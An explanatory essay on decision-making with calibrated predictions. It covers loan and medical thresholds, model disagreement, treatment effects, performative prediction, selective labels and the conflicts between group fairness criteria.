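Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen discusses the case as an example of a choice of category. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped women differently would have got a different number, and both numbers could be calibrated.

The loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose applicants divide equally into four types, and the table gives the share of each type that repays. Model A uses only employment and Model B only savings:

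| | Savings | No savings | Model A's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent job** | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **No permanent job** | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **Model B's prediction** | 0.85 | 0.70 | |

An applicant with a permanent job and no savings has a 0.90 probability of repaying in Model A and 0.70 in Model B, so the bank would lend if it used Model A and refuse if it used Model B. Both numbers are correct, but for different groups of people. A model with both features would give 0.85, and the bank would lend. Adding features cannot reduce the best achievable average utility as long as the predictions stay calibrated, but it leaves fewer past cases to learn from in each group.

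A bank that has only the two predictions can still use the fact that both are calibrated. Applicants with permanent jobs repay 90% of the time on average. Half of them have savings, and that half repays at most 100% of the time, so the half without savings must repay at least 80% of the time. The bank can therefore lend to this second half without expecting a loss. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies decisions of this kind, in which several calibrated experts disagree and the decision maker may never see the outcomes. Its main benchmark is the highest payoff the decision maker can guarantee for every sequence of outcomes consistent with the experts' calibration.

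Models can also disagree when they use the same features and data, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an applicant whom one model would refuse and an equally accurate model would approve, and who may reasonably ask why the bank used the model it did. In medicine, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), the same patient's predicted risk may be low, medium or high depending on the model, and the treatment may range from monitoring to intensive care.

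Such disagreements matter most close to the threshold. If two models give an applicant 0.90 and 0.97, the bank lends either way. If they give 0.78 and 0.82, the decision depends on which model the bank uses. The bank has little at stake, since lending has an expected utility of −10 by one model and 10 by the other. The applicant has more at stake. With the utilities that Hertweck and colleagues chose for applicants, at p = 0.8 a loan has an expected utility of 7 and a refusal −0.8.

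One response is to identify these cases before deciding them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that companies supplying models under the European Union's AI law measure and report how much the predictions of comparably accurate models conflict for each person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* finds that combining several models and making no prediction in unclear cases reduces these conflicts and improves accuracy. A doctor or loan officer then has to decide the remaining cases, preferably with new information. A further test is most useful when the predicted probability is near the threshold.

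The problem may also be smaller than one would expect from the number of competing models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of predictions that released prisoners will reoffend, finds that the problem depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and that many different models may still agree about most people. The paper suggests that where models disagree around the threshold, an institution could follow its existing principles, for example by giving the person the benefit of the doubt.

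For the bank, that would mean lending whenever any reasonable model puts the applicant's probability of repaying above 0.8. If the applicants on whom the models disagree repay 78% of the time, lending to them costs an average of 10 per loan. If they repay 70% of the time, it costs 50. As the bank consults more models, more applicants will have at least one favourable prediction, so losses stay small only if the bank limits which models count and how far below 0.8 the other models' predictions may fall.

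## What if the decision changes the outcome or hides it?

Even a perfectly calibrated probability is safe to act on only if Y would be the same whichever option the decision maker chose. The threshold rule assumes this or, in decision theory's terms, that the states of the world are independent of the acts. The decision to carry an umbrella meets this condition, since carrying one does not affect the rain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that decision with a doctor's decision to prescribe a drug, which is meant to change what happens to the patient.

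Ignoring the difference leads to absurd advice. Suppose Y = 1 is a heart attack within the next year, which has a utility of −100 for the patient, and a preventive drug has side effects worth −10:

| | Y = 1 (heart attack) | Y = 0 (no heart attack) |
|---|---|---|
| **D = 1 (treat)** | −110 | −10 |
| **D = 0 (do not treat)** | −100 | 0 |

Not treating is better by 10 in both columns, so no single value of p could ever justify the drug. The mistake is to use the same p in both rows when the drug exists to lower it. The corrected rule needs a probability for each option. Let p₁ be the probability that Y = 1 if the decision maker acts, and p₀ the probability that Y = 1 if not:

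EU(D = 1) = p₁ × u₁₁ + (1 − p₁) × u₁₀

EU(D = 0) = p₀ × u₀₁ + (1 − p₀) × u₀₀

If the drug lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.10, treating has an expected utility of −11 − 9 = −20, and not treating has −30, so the doctor should treat. This is still choosing by expected utility, using the risk under each choice.

In the loan table, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay the loan if they got it, so refusing them does not change Y. But the bank may change Y through the interest rate it sets, and if it refuses the loan, it never finds out what Y was.

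### Risk and benefit

The drug may help some patients much more than others:

| | Risk without the drug (p₀) | Risk with the drug (p₁) | Reduction | Expected utility, no drug | Expected utility, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First patient** | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −60 | −65 |
| **Second patient** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −30 | −20 |

A doctor with one dose who ranks patients by risk gives it to the first patient. A doctor who ranks them by benefit gives it to the second. Treating 100 patients like the first would prevent about 5 heart attacks, and treating 100 like the second would prevent about 20. The first patient should not take the drug even if there is enough for everyone, because a reduction of 0.05 is worth 5 and the side effects cost 10. In general, if an event costs L and the treatment costs k whatever happens, the doctor should treat when

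p₀ − p₁ > k/L

The threshold now applies to the reduction in risk, and here it is 0.10.

Ranking by risk gives the right order if those at most risk also benefit most. A drug that removed a third of everyone's risk would lower the first patient's risk from 0.60 to 0.40 and the second's from 0.30 to 0.20. Liu and colleagues point out that prediction is also enough if one action works for nearly everybody. In Los Angeles County, researchers have used records from several public services to predict who is about to become homeless, so that the county can offer those people cash. If the money almost always prevents homelessness, the county only has to find the people at risk.

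In other programmes, people's risk is unrelated to how much the programme helps them. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that makes unemployed people attend training and job services if a model predicts they will claim benefits for a long time. One version of the model predicted this better than earlier ones, but the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

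Ordinary records can also hide the effect of past treatment. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that made these patients low-risk. The model's p was a mixture of p₀ and p₁ that depended on how doctors had treated patients in the past.

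Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so researchers compare treated and untreated patients with the same features. If treatment was assigned at random, the difference between the two groups estimates p₁ − p₀. Without randomisation, the comparison is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

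### A field study of student reminders

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used randomised trials at the City University of New York to compare the two ways of targeting. The university and ideas42, a behavioural research organisation, sent students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid by 30 June. The 2017 trial covered 25,167 students at three community colleges. A random half received the reminders, and the other half received only the colleges' usual emails. The share who filed on time was 37% without the reminders and 43% with them.

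Athey and colleagues then used the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had sent reminders to only half of the students:

| How to choose the half who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| **At random** | 50% |
| **Lowest predicted chance of filing** | Less than a third |
| **Highest effect, estimated directly** | About 68% |
| **Highest effect, estimated from the predicted chance of filing** | About 75% |

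Sending reminders to the students least likely to file would have been worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that reminders help most when students are already close to filing, and rarely work on those who are unlikely to file at all.

The most successful method assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor raises a 37% chance to 43%, it raises a 50% chance to about 56%, but a 5% chance only to 6.3% and a 95% chance only to about 96%. The method therefore gives priority for reminders to students whose chance of filing is near the middle. It did better than directly estimating the reminder's effect on each student because those estimates were noisy, whereas the chance of filing without a reminder is easy to predict.

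The colleges did not use any of these rules. The researchers tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to build it, which makes the comparison credible for similar students and reminders. Reminders are cheap enough to send to everyone, so choosing who gets help matters more when the help is scarce, as with personal advising. Targeting the students most likely to file would have worked fairly well too, but nobody could have known that without an experiment.

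Some decision makers have good reasons to favour those at greatest risk. Liu and colleagues note that helping the neediest first can be a moral aim in itself, even if others would gain more. A decision maker with that aim can give extra weight to gains for the neediest, but should not assume that those gains are the largest.

### Counting the same event twice

Doctors who overlook the effect of treatment on Y can also count one probability twice. They do this when they apply the classic medical threshold to a disease defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how large the error can be.

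Their example is a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug against blood clots, in patients who had already completed 6 or 12 months of treatment for a clot. Another clot formed in 7.1% of those who took a placebo and 1.3% of those who took the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the harm from bleeding at 4.8% and at first count a bleed as being as bad as a clot. With these figures, the classic formula gives a threshold of

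0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83%

The benefit in the formula already includes the patient's 7.1% risk of a new clot. A doctor who compared this threshold with that risk would discount the benefit twice for the same uncertainty, and would withhold the drug.

The patient has already had a clot, so their tendency to form clots is certain. The remaining question is whether the drug prevents enough clots to outweigh the bleeding. If M is the risk of a clot without the drug, the benefit is greater when 0.812 × M is above 0.048, or M is above 5.9%. The average patient in the trial had a risk of 7.1% and so should take the drug. Comparing p₀ − p₁ with k/L gives the same answer, because 7.1 − 1.3 = 5.8 percentage points, which is more than 4.8. For most patients, who consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, the threshold for M falls to 4.4%.

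To avoid double counting, the doctor has to decide what Y is before filling in the table. If Y is a present condition, one probability is enough, and the effect of treatment belongs in the utilities. If Y is a later event, each option needs its own probability, and the utilities should reflect the event and the side effects but not the chance of either.

### Predictions that change behaviour

A prediction can change the outcome being predicted, even if nobody intends it to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. In their example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take other roads.

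People may also change their features to get a better prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of predictions influencing the outcomes they predict. Wang and colleagues mention borrowers who take out shop credit cards to raise their credit scores, which doesn't make them more able to repay. As more people do this, borrowers with a given score become less likely to repay on average.

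Lenders usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on newer data. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows what retraining can achieve. Suppose half of all applicants are good risks and half are poor risks. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of the good risks and 30% of the poor ones would repay. Raising an applicant's prediction by one percentage point raises their actual chance of repaying by a fifth of a point, because the bank offers them better terms. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

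| Model | Predictions (good, poor) | Actual repayment (good, poor) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the original data** | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.194 |
| **Retrained until it stops changing** | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.188 |
| **Lowest possible error** | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.183 |

The second model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model fits the outcomes it produces better. Its predictions are calibrated, and retraining would return the same model. The third is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the outcomes it produces. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which drives the groups further apart and makes repayment easier to predict.

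Neither model is good for the poor risks, because 25% or 23% of them repay instead of 30%. A bank that only compares predictions with later repayments would consider the second model a complete success.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in people's behaviour and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where it settles on the model with the largest error, counting the model's own influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews later refinements, including methods that slow down retraining to prevent large jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) discusses predictors that shape outcomes and still produce forecasts that no practical test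 can distinguish from the truth, and whether such predictors are valuable.

These methods are designed to predict accurately, but the bank wants profit. It would do better to estimate the chance of repayment at each interest rate it might offer and then choose the rate with the highest expected utility. This again requires one probability per option, and the bank could collect the data by varying its rates at random within a narrow range.

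### Accurate models that do harm

The consequences are more serious in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients whom it would have helped.

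Some invented figures show why the model still looks good. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone, and the two types of tumour are equally common:

| | Survival before (everyone treated) | Survival after (only slow-growing tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow-growing tumours** | 70% | 70% |
| **Fast-growing tumours** | 50% | 30% |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months. Medical researchers often judge a model by its *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the worse predictions now die even more often.

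Discrimination, whether good or falling, is therefore no evidence of whether a model helps or harms. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors treat them, lowering their risk to that of everyone else. The model can then no longer separate the two groups, because the treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that hospitals that monitor only accuracy may keep harmful models and withdraw useful ones.

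A calibration check would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 50% survival for a group where only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a hospital used to treat everyone or no one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If every group's predictions still match its outcomes, the new policy has not changed anyone's chances.

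The word "useless" is too strong in one respect. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients it did not help, survival and the model's calibration would have stayed the same, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. The result also does not apply to models that diagnose a present condition. Surgery does not change whether a tumour was malignant, so a diagnostic model can save lives and stay calibrated.

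The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, in which harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects. It includes no records of deployed models, but the conditions are realistic. Doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to withhold ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the model excluded people who had had stem-cell transplants, their survival might fall further. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not notice, because none of them would receive it.

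*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This helps only partly, because doctors may choose to treat these patients when they look stronger than their records suggest. It is more reliable to predict survival with and without the treatment, and to test the resulting policy in a randomised trial that measures patients' outcomes.

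### Outcomes that nobody sees

The hospital in the ECMO example has the same difficulty as a bank, which never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the label Y exists only for the people the decision maker selects. Wang and colleagues give two commercial examples. Upstart, a lending company, has repayment data only on people who received loans, and HireVue, which assesses job candidates, trains its models on people an employer has already hired.

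With a fixed threshold, the bank gets the data to correct some prediction errors but not others. If it overestimates one group's chance of repaying, predicting 0.85 when the truth is 0.75, it lends, loses money, and sees the defaults in its records. If it underestimates another group's chance, predicting 0.75 when the truth is 0.90, it refuses everyone in the group and gives up an expected 50 on each, but never sees the repayments that would contradict its prediction. Its records may then show perfect calibration, since they contain only the people it accepted.

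In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that collecting more data under the same lending rule need not lead to a better rule. Suppose the original rule refuses a group that would be worth lending to. The data then include nobody from that group, so two rules that treat the originally accepted applicants alike score the same, however they treat everyone else. At least one of the rules that score best on these data will therefore still refuse the group and earn less than the best possible rule. For example, if a prejudiced loan officer turned away a whole social group, a model trained on that officer's loans would be trained on no data about that group.

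### Lending at random in order to learn

Kilbertus and colleagues propose replacing the fixed threshold with a rule that gives every type of applicant some chance of acceptance. Applicants with good predictions would still be much more likely to get a loan, but the bank would occasionally accept someone the threshold would reject.

Suppose 1,000 applicants a year have a predicted repayment probability of 0.75, and the bank lends to a random 50 of them. If the prediction is right, each loan loses an average of 25, so the experiment costs 1,250. If the true probability is 0.90, about 45 of the 50 will repay. The chance of 45 or more repayments would be below 1% if the prediction were right, so the bank would have strong evidence that the prediction was too low. It could then lend to the whole group and gain about 50,000 a year. If the experiment reliably shows whether the true probability is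 0.90, even a 3% chance that it is makes the experiment worthwhile within a year of lending to the group.

A lender runs a background check before a loan to get information about the applicant. Making the loan also provides information, which helps the lender decide about later applicants. The threshold rule omits this benefit because it considers each applicant alone. Expected utility can include it as part of the value of lending.

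Randomisation also lets the bank correct its records. If it accepts 5% of a group at random, each accepted applicant stands for 20, so the bank can weight their repayments by 20. Athey and colleagues used such weights to estimate the results of reminder policies that nobody had tried. If a group has no chance of acceptance, the bank has no repayments from it to weight.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, Kilbertus and colleagues found that learning a decision rule in this way worked better than learning to predict and then applying a threshold. But they compared it with a simple form of prediction, and they acknowledge that a model accounting for missing data or its own uncertainty might avoid the problem. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

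The main difficulty with randomising is who it may harm. A borrower who gets a loan through a lottery and defaults may be worse off than one whom the bank refused. But with the utilities that Hertweck and colleagues assigned to applicants, the loan is still better for the applicant at p = 0.75, with an expected utility of 6.25 against −0.75 for a refusal. The choice is harder for courts. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court, but releasing defendants at random puts other people at risk, and detaining them at random would be plainly unjust. Randomisation is easiest to defend close to the threshold, where the decision maker has little to lose by either choice.

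### Do these failures make the systems illegitimate?

Wang and colleagues argue that such problems undermine *predictive optimization*, their term for the class of systems in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and lending.

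They list seven flaws, including the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it, training data that do not match the people affected, and the lack of a workable way to appeal. For each of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, they report either concrete or partial evidence. The partial evidence sometimes comes from a related application or from their own analysis because, they say, some developers are secretive.

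Wang and colleagues hold that a system must at least achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise, since the public accepted it on those terms. This argument does not require a full theory of legitimacy. The flaws come from the way developers build such systems, so new systems will probably share them. Developers should therefore have to show that their tools are not harmful, instead of critics having to prove that they are. Wang and colleagues call these systems "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they say instead that the approach fails "on its own terms".

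The main opposing view is that many policy problems need only a prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors used the umbrella example to argue for this view, and proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit from it. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived longer than a year. Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of these decisions would be wrong.

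That count treats both errors as equally bad, which the threshold rule does not. Ignoring the benefit to patients who would get the operations instead, postponement is justified on average if a futile operation is at least 3.7 times as bad as a delay. A stronger objection of theirs is that the proposal assumes all patients with the same risk of dying would benefit equally from surgery, when some may recover much more slowly or suffer complications.

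A broader reply is that the alternatives have the same flaws. Judges never see what detained defendants would have done, and a doctor who stops treatment because she expects it to fail helps make that prediction come true. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would leave the problems unsolved or cause other serious harms. The alternatives they suggest include simple public categories, like the age groups used for COVID-19 vaccination, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also demand less of a system when little is at stake, as with a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

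Results from deployed systems are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts that found little or no effect. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) finds that current methods of allocating lungs, livers and kidneys cannot guarantee better results than random selection. These methods may still do better in practice, but the finding supports requiring evidence about results as well as accuracy.

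Barocas, Kapoor, Narayanan and Wang are also among the many co-authors of Liu and colleagues' paper, which recommends designing and testing predictive systems as interventions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a repaired system. Wang and colleagues say that each repair moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization as they define it. Repairs also make the approach less appealing, since a lender or court could no longer just train a model on old records and start using it. Estimating effects takes experiments, and a bank may have to wait years to see whether a loan is repaid.

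## Why does maximising expected utility not ensure fairness?

A bank with complete data, correct probabilities and the right threshold can still lend to twice as large a share of one social group as of another. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and that their features sort them into two types, with repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Group A has 800 applicants with the higher probability and 200 with the lower, while group B has 400 and 600. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank lends only to applicants with the higher probability, so 80% of group A and 40% of group B get loans. The bank's expected gain is 60,000, and no other rule has a higher one.

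### A goal outside the utility table

Baumann and Heitz call fairness a "social desideratum", something society wants from decisions, and say it has no direct connection with the decision maker's goals. A rule that serves only those goals can therefore be fair only by accident. If group B happened to have the same mix of types as group A, the bank would lend to 80% of each group without having done anything to make the rates equal.

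Changing the bank's utilities does not help. With a threshold below 0.4 everyone gets a loan, and with one above 0.9 nobody does. With any threshold in between, the bank lends to 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The four cells of the utility table describe one loan at a time, so they cannot include a comparison between groups. The bank in this example also ignores group membership, but Baumann and Heitz point out that this does not prevent unfairness, because other features often carry the same information.

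They found a similar gap in records of American defendants that include data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They trained their own model on these records and applied the rule that makes the most correct decisions, which is to detain anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the rule would have detained 35% of the African Americans and 21% of the Caucasians.

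Hertweck and colleagues likewise think such systems are very unlikely to be fair, because their designers optimise them for other goals. They allow one exception, a decision maker whose main goal is fairness. But unequal percentages alone do not prove that a rule is unfair. The bank could reply that more people in group A would repay, and whether that justifies the difference depends on what fairness requires.

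### How to measure fairness between groups

*Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2019) proposes a principle that compares what people in different groups can expect from a decision rule. To apply it, one must first specify a benefit, the groups and a justifier.

The *benefit* (U_DS) is what decision subjects gain or lose. It can be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, or it can come from a full utility table for the applicant. The *groups* (G) are ones that matter in social life but whose members have no special claim to better treatment, such as men and women. People born on odd and even dates are not groups in this sense. The *justifier* (J) is whatever makes it just for some people to expect more benefit than others, such as need or merit.

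The principle, *fair equality of chances*, requires that for all groups g and g′ and every value j of the justifier,

E(U_DS | J = j, G = g) = E(U_DS | J = j, G = g′)

In words, people with an equal claim to a benefit should have the same expected benefit, whatever group they belong to.

The principle allows for individual bad luck. Every court system convicts some innocent people and acquits others, and Loi and colleagues do not call that unfair in itself. But they would call it unfair if courts convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if the cause were not race but something reliably correlated with it. They present the principle as a necessary condition for fairness, since a procedure could be unfair in other ways. The principle also does not specify what J should be, and most disagreements about fairness between groups depend on that choice.

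### Three criteria from one principle

Baumann and Heitz show that the standard group fairness criteria follow from different choices of benefit and justifier. Suppose first that the benefit is the loan itself (U_DS = D) and that nothing justifies an inequality. The average benefit in a group is then the share of its members who get loans, so the principle requires *equal selection rates*, also known as independence:

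P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Now suppose that the benefit is still the loan, but that people who would repay have a stronger claim to it (J = Y). The principle then compares repayers only with repayers and defaulters only with defaulters. It requires *equal error rates*, also known as separation, for both y = 1 and y = 0:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

Finally, suppose that the benefit lies in the outcome (U_DS = Y) and that the decision is what justifies an inequality (J = D). People who receive the same decision must then have the same chance of a good outcome. This is *equal meaning of decisions*, also known as sufficiency, for both d = 1 and d = 0:

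P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B)

The bank's rule meets only the last of these:

| Criterion | Share compared | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal selection rates** | Applicants who get a loan | 80% | 40% |
| **Equal error rates** | Would-be repayers who get a loan | 90% | 60% |
| | Would-be defaulters who get a loan | 40% | 10% |
| **Equal meaning of decisions** | Borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
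| | Refused applicants who would have repaid | 40% | 40% |

Even this success depends on the example having only two types of applicant. If one group had many applicants just above the threshold and the other had many far above it, borrowers from the first group would repay less often.

A fuller measure of the benefit can change how the groups compare. Hertweck and colleagues assigned applicants a utility of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for being refused when they would have repaid, and 0 for being refused when they would have defaulted. Among applicants who would repay, expected utility is 8.9 in group A and 5.6 in group B. Among those who would default, group B is better off, at −0.5 compared with −2 in group A, because more of its members are refused and so avoid a debt they cannot pay.

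Baumann and Heitz extend the principle to cases where only some values of the justifier matter morally. If only people who would repay have a claim to fair treatment, it is enough to equalise the 90% and the 60%. They add that this is hard to defend if a default harms the borrower, since fairness might then include distributing that harm equally. For the defendants, they compare only people who would not reoffend, because they see wrongful detention as the main moral issue.

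Loi and colleagues illustrate equal error rates with a city that gives cash to keep children in school. If only children who would otherwise drop out have a claim to the money, such children should be equally likely to get it whatever their race. For equal meaning of decisions, which is harder to justify, they imagine a company that lets amateurs drive a racing car and advises the riskier ones against it. If people who ignore the advice lose their claim to safety, fairness requires only that everyone who receives the same advice has the same chance of surviving. They admit that this moral view is unusual. Applied to loans, it would mean that the bank's own refusal justifies the applicant's worse prospects, which few rejected applicants would accept.

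### Why the criteria conflict

The bank cannot escape the choice by meeting all three criteria. Let b be the share of a group who would repay, r₁ the share of its would-be repayers who get loans, r₀ the share of its would-be defaulters who get loans, and v the share of its borrowers who repay. Among all members of the group, b × r₁ are borrowers who repay and (1 − b) × r₀ are borrowers who default. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among borrowers is therefore

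(1 − v)/v = (1 − b)/b × r₀/r₁

For group A, this is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.9 = 1/9, and for group B it is 0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.6 = 1/9. The ratios match because the different error rates exactly offset the different repayment rates. If r₁ and r₀ were the same in both groups, v would have to differ, unless the bank never lent to anyone who defaults.

Equal selection rates conflict with both of the other criteria. The selection rate is b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₀. If two groups have equal error rates but different values of b, their selection rates also differ unless r₁ = r₀, meaning that repayers and defaulters are equally likely to get a loan, as in a lottery. And if two groups had the same selection rate, the same repayment rate among accepted applicants and the same repayment rate among refused applicants, their overall repayment rates would be equal, which contradicts the assumption that b differs.

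Better prediction removes only part of the conflict. A bank that knew Y, whether each applicant will repay, would lend to everyone who repays and nobody who defaults. Its error rates would then be equal in both groups, and its decisions would predict repayment equally well in both. But it would still lend to 80% of group A and 60% of group B, because those are the shares who repay.

According to *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022), critics judged COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, biased against minority groups because its error rates differed between groups, while other researchers found that its scores meant roughly the same thing for each group. Both findings can be true, because when predictions are imperfect and groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group.

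### When equal meaning is a matter of fairness

Loi and Heitz argue that neither side of such a dispute is right in general. They discuss *calibration between groups*, which requires that Y = 1 occur equally often in every group among people with the same score. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines it. On this definition, an act discriminates if it treats someone worse because they belong to a socially important group and many such acts would leave that group worse off relative to others. An act also discriminates if it comes from animosity or a belief that the group is inferior.

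In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If p is the probability of liking the film, the expected utility of watching is 2p − 1, so each should watch when p is above 0.5. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rule gives an average utility of 0.25 per film.

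The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Suppose the service overstates Bob's chances by 0.2. He then watches films with a true probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and his average falls to 0.21. If the service treats all men this way, men are worse off than women because of their sex, and Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against them.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob, because some errors lose him more utility than others. Watching a film with a true probability of 0.1 loses him 0.8 on average, while watching one with a probability of 0.4 loses him only 0.2. Men and women could therefore watch equally many films they should have skipped and still lose different amounts. Miscalibration does no harm to a viewer whose cut-off is 0.5 if it never moves a score across 0.5, but other viewers have different cut-offs. Someone who could read a book worth 0.5 instead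 should watch only if p is above 0.75. A service with many users is therefore likely to mislead some of them.

In the second case, a judge decides whether to release prisoners. The only harm that counts is detaining a prisoner who would not reoffend, and it is set at 1. The judge has a calibrated risk score but uses different thresholds for men and women, so that the same share of non-reoffenders of each sex stays in prison. When men and women reoffend at different rates, the labels "high risk" and "low risk" then correspond to different chances of reoffending for each sex. But men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same average harm, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination.

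This result depends on whom one averages over. If 60% of men and 80% of women would not reoffend, and the judge detains 20% of the non-reoffenders in each group, then 12% of all men and 16% of all women are harmed. To equalise harm among all prisoners while still detaining 20% of the non-reoffending men, the judge would have to detain 15% of the non-reoffending women. Loi and Heitz prove that equalising harm among all prisoners does not require calibration between groups either.

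The two cases differ in who makes the decision. Ann and Bob decide for themselves, so they need a score that matches the actual probabilities. The prisoners never use the score, but the judge's label affects them. One could object that the judge's underlying score is calibrated for both sexes, so the case shows only that the labels need not be calibrated. Loi and Heitz reply that the labels are what help or harm the prisoners. The objection still limits the conclusion, because a judge without a calibrated score would find it harder to equalise the harm and would probably make worse decisions for everyone.

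The film case is also relevant to a dispute about what fairness applies to. Scantamburlo and colleagues hold that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions, not predictions. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats systematic errors in predictions about one group as a separate problem from an unjust allocation of goods. The service that misleads Bob makes such errors and allocates nothing, yet the errors harm him only through his own decisions about what to watch.

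### Putting fairness inside the utility

Many economists and some computer scientists reject the starting point of this approach, and argue that a decision maker who cares about fairness should include it in the utility and then maximise expected utility as usual. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018) objects that comparing accuracy with a single fairness measure reduces the interests of many people to two numbers. It instead treats the task as maximising social welfare.

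In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) consider a planner who fills a limited number of places. The planner chooses the people whose predicted outcomes have the highest sum, after multiplying each outcome by a weight for the person's group. Suppose the places are loans, and repayment counts 1.2 times as much from group B as from group A. An applicant from group B with a 0.8 probability of repaying then scores 0.96 and goes ahead of one from group A with a probability of 0.9.

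The predicted probability remains 0.8. Rambachan and colleagues prove that a planner's concern for equity is never a reason to change the predictive model, because distorting the model would only destroy information the planner could use. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, had already argued that a preference for fairness should affect only how one uses the predictions. In their college admissions example, giving the model information about race can increase both equity and efficiency.

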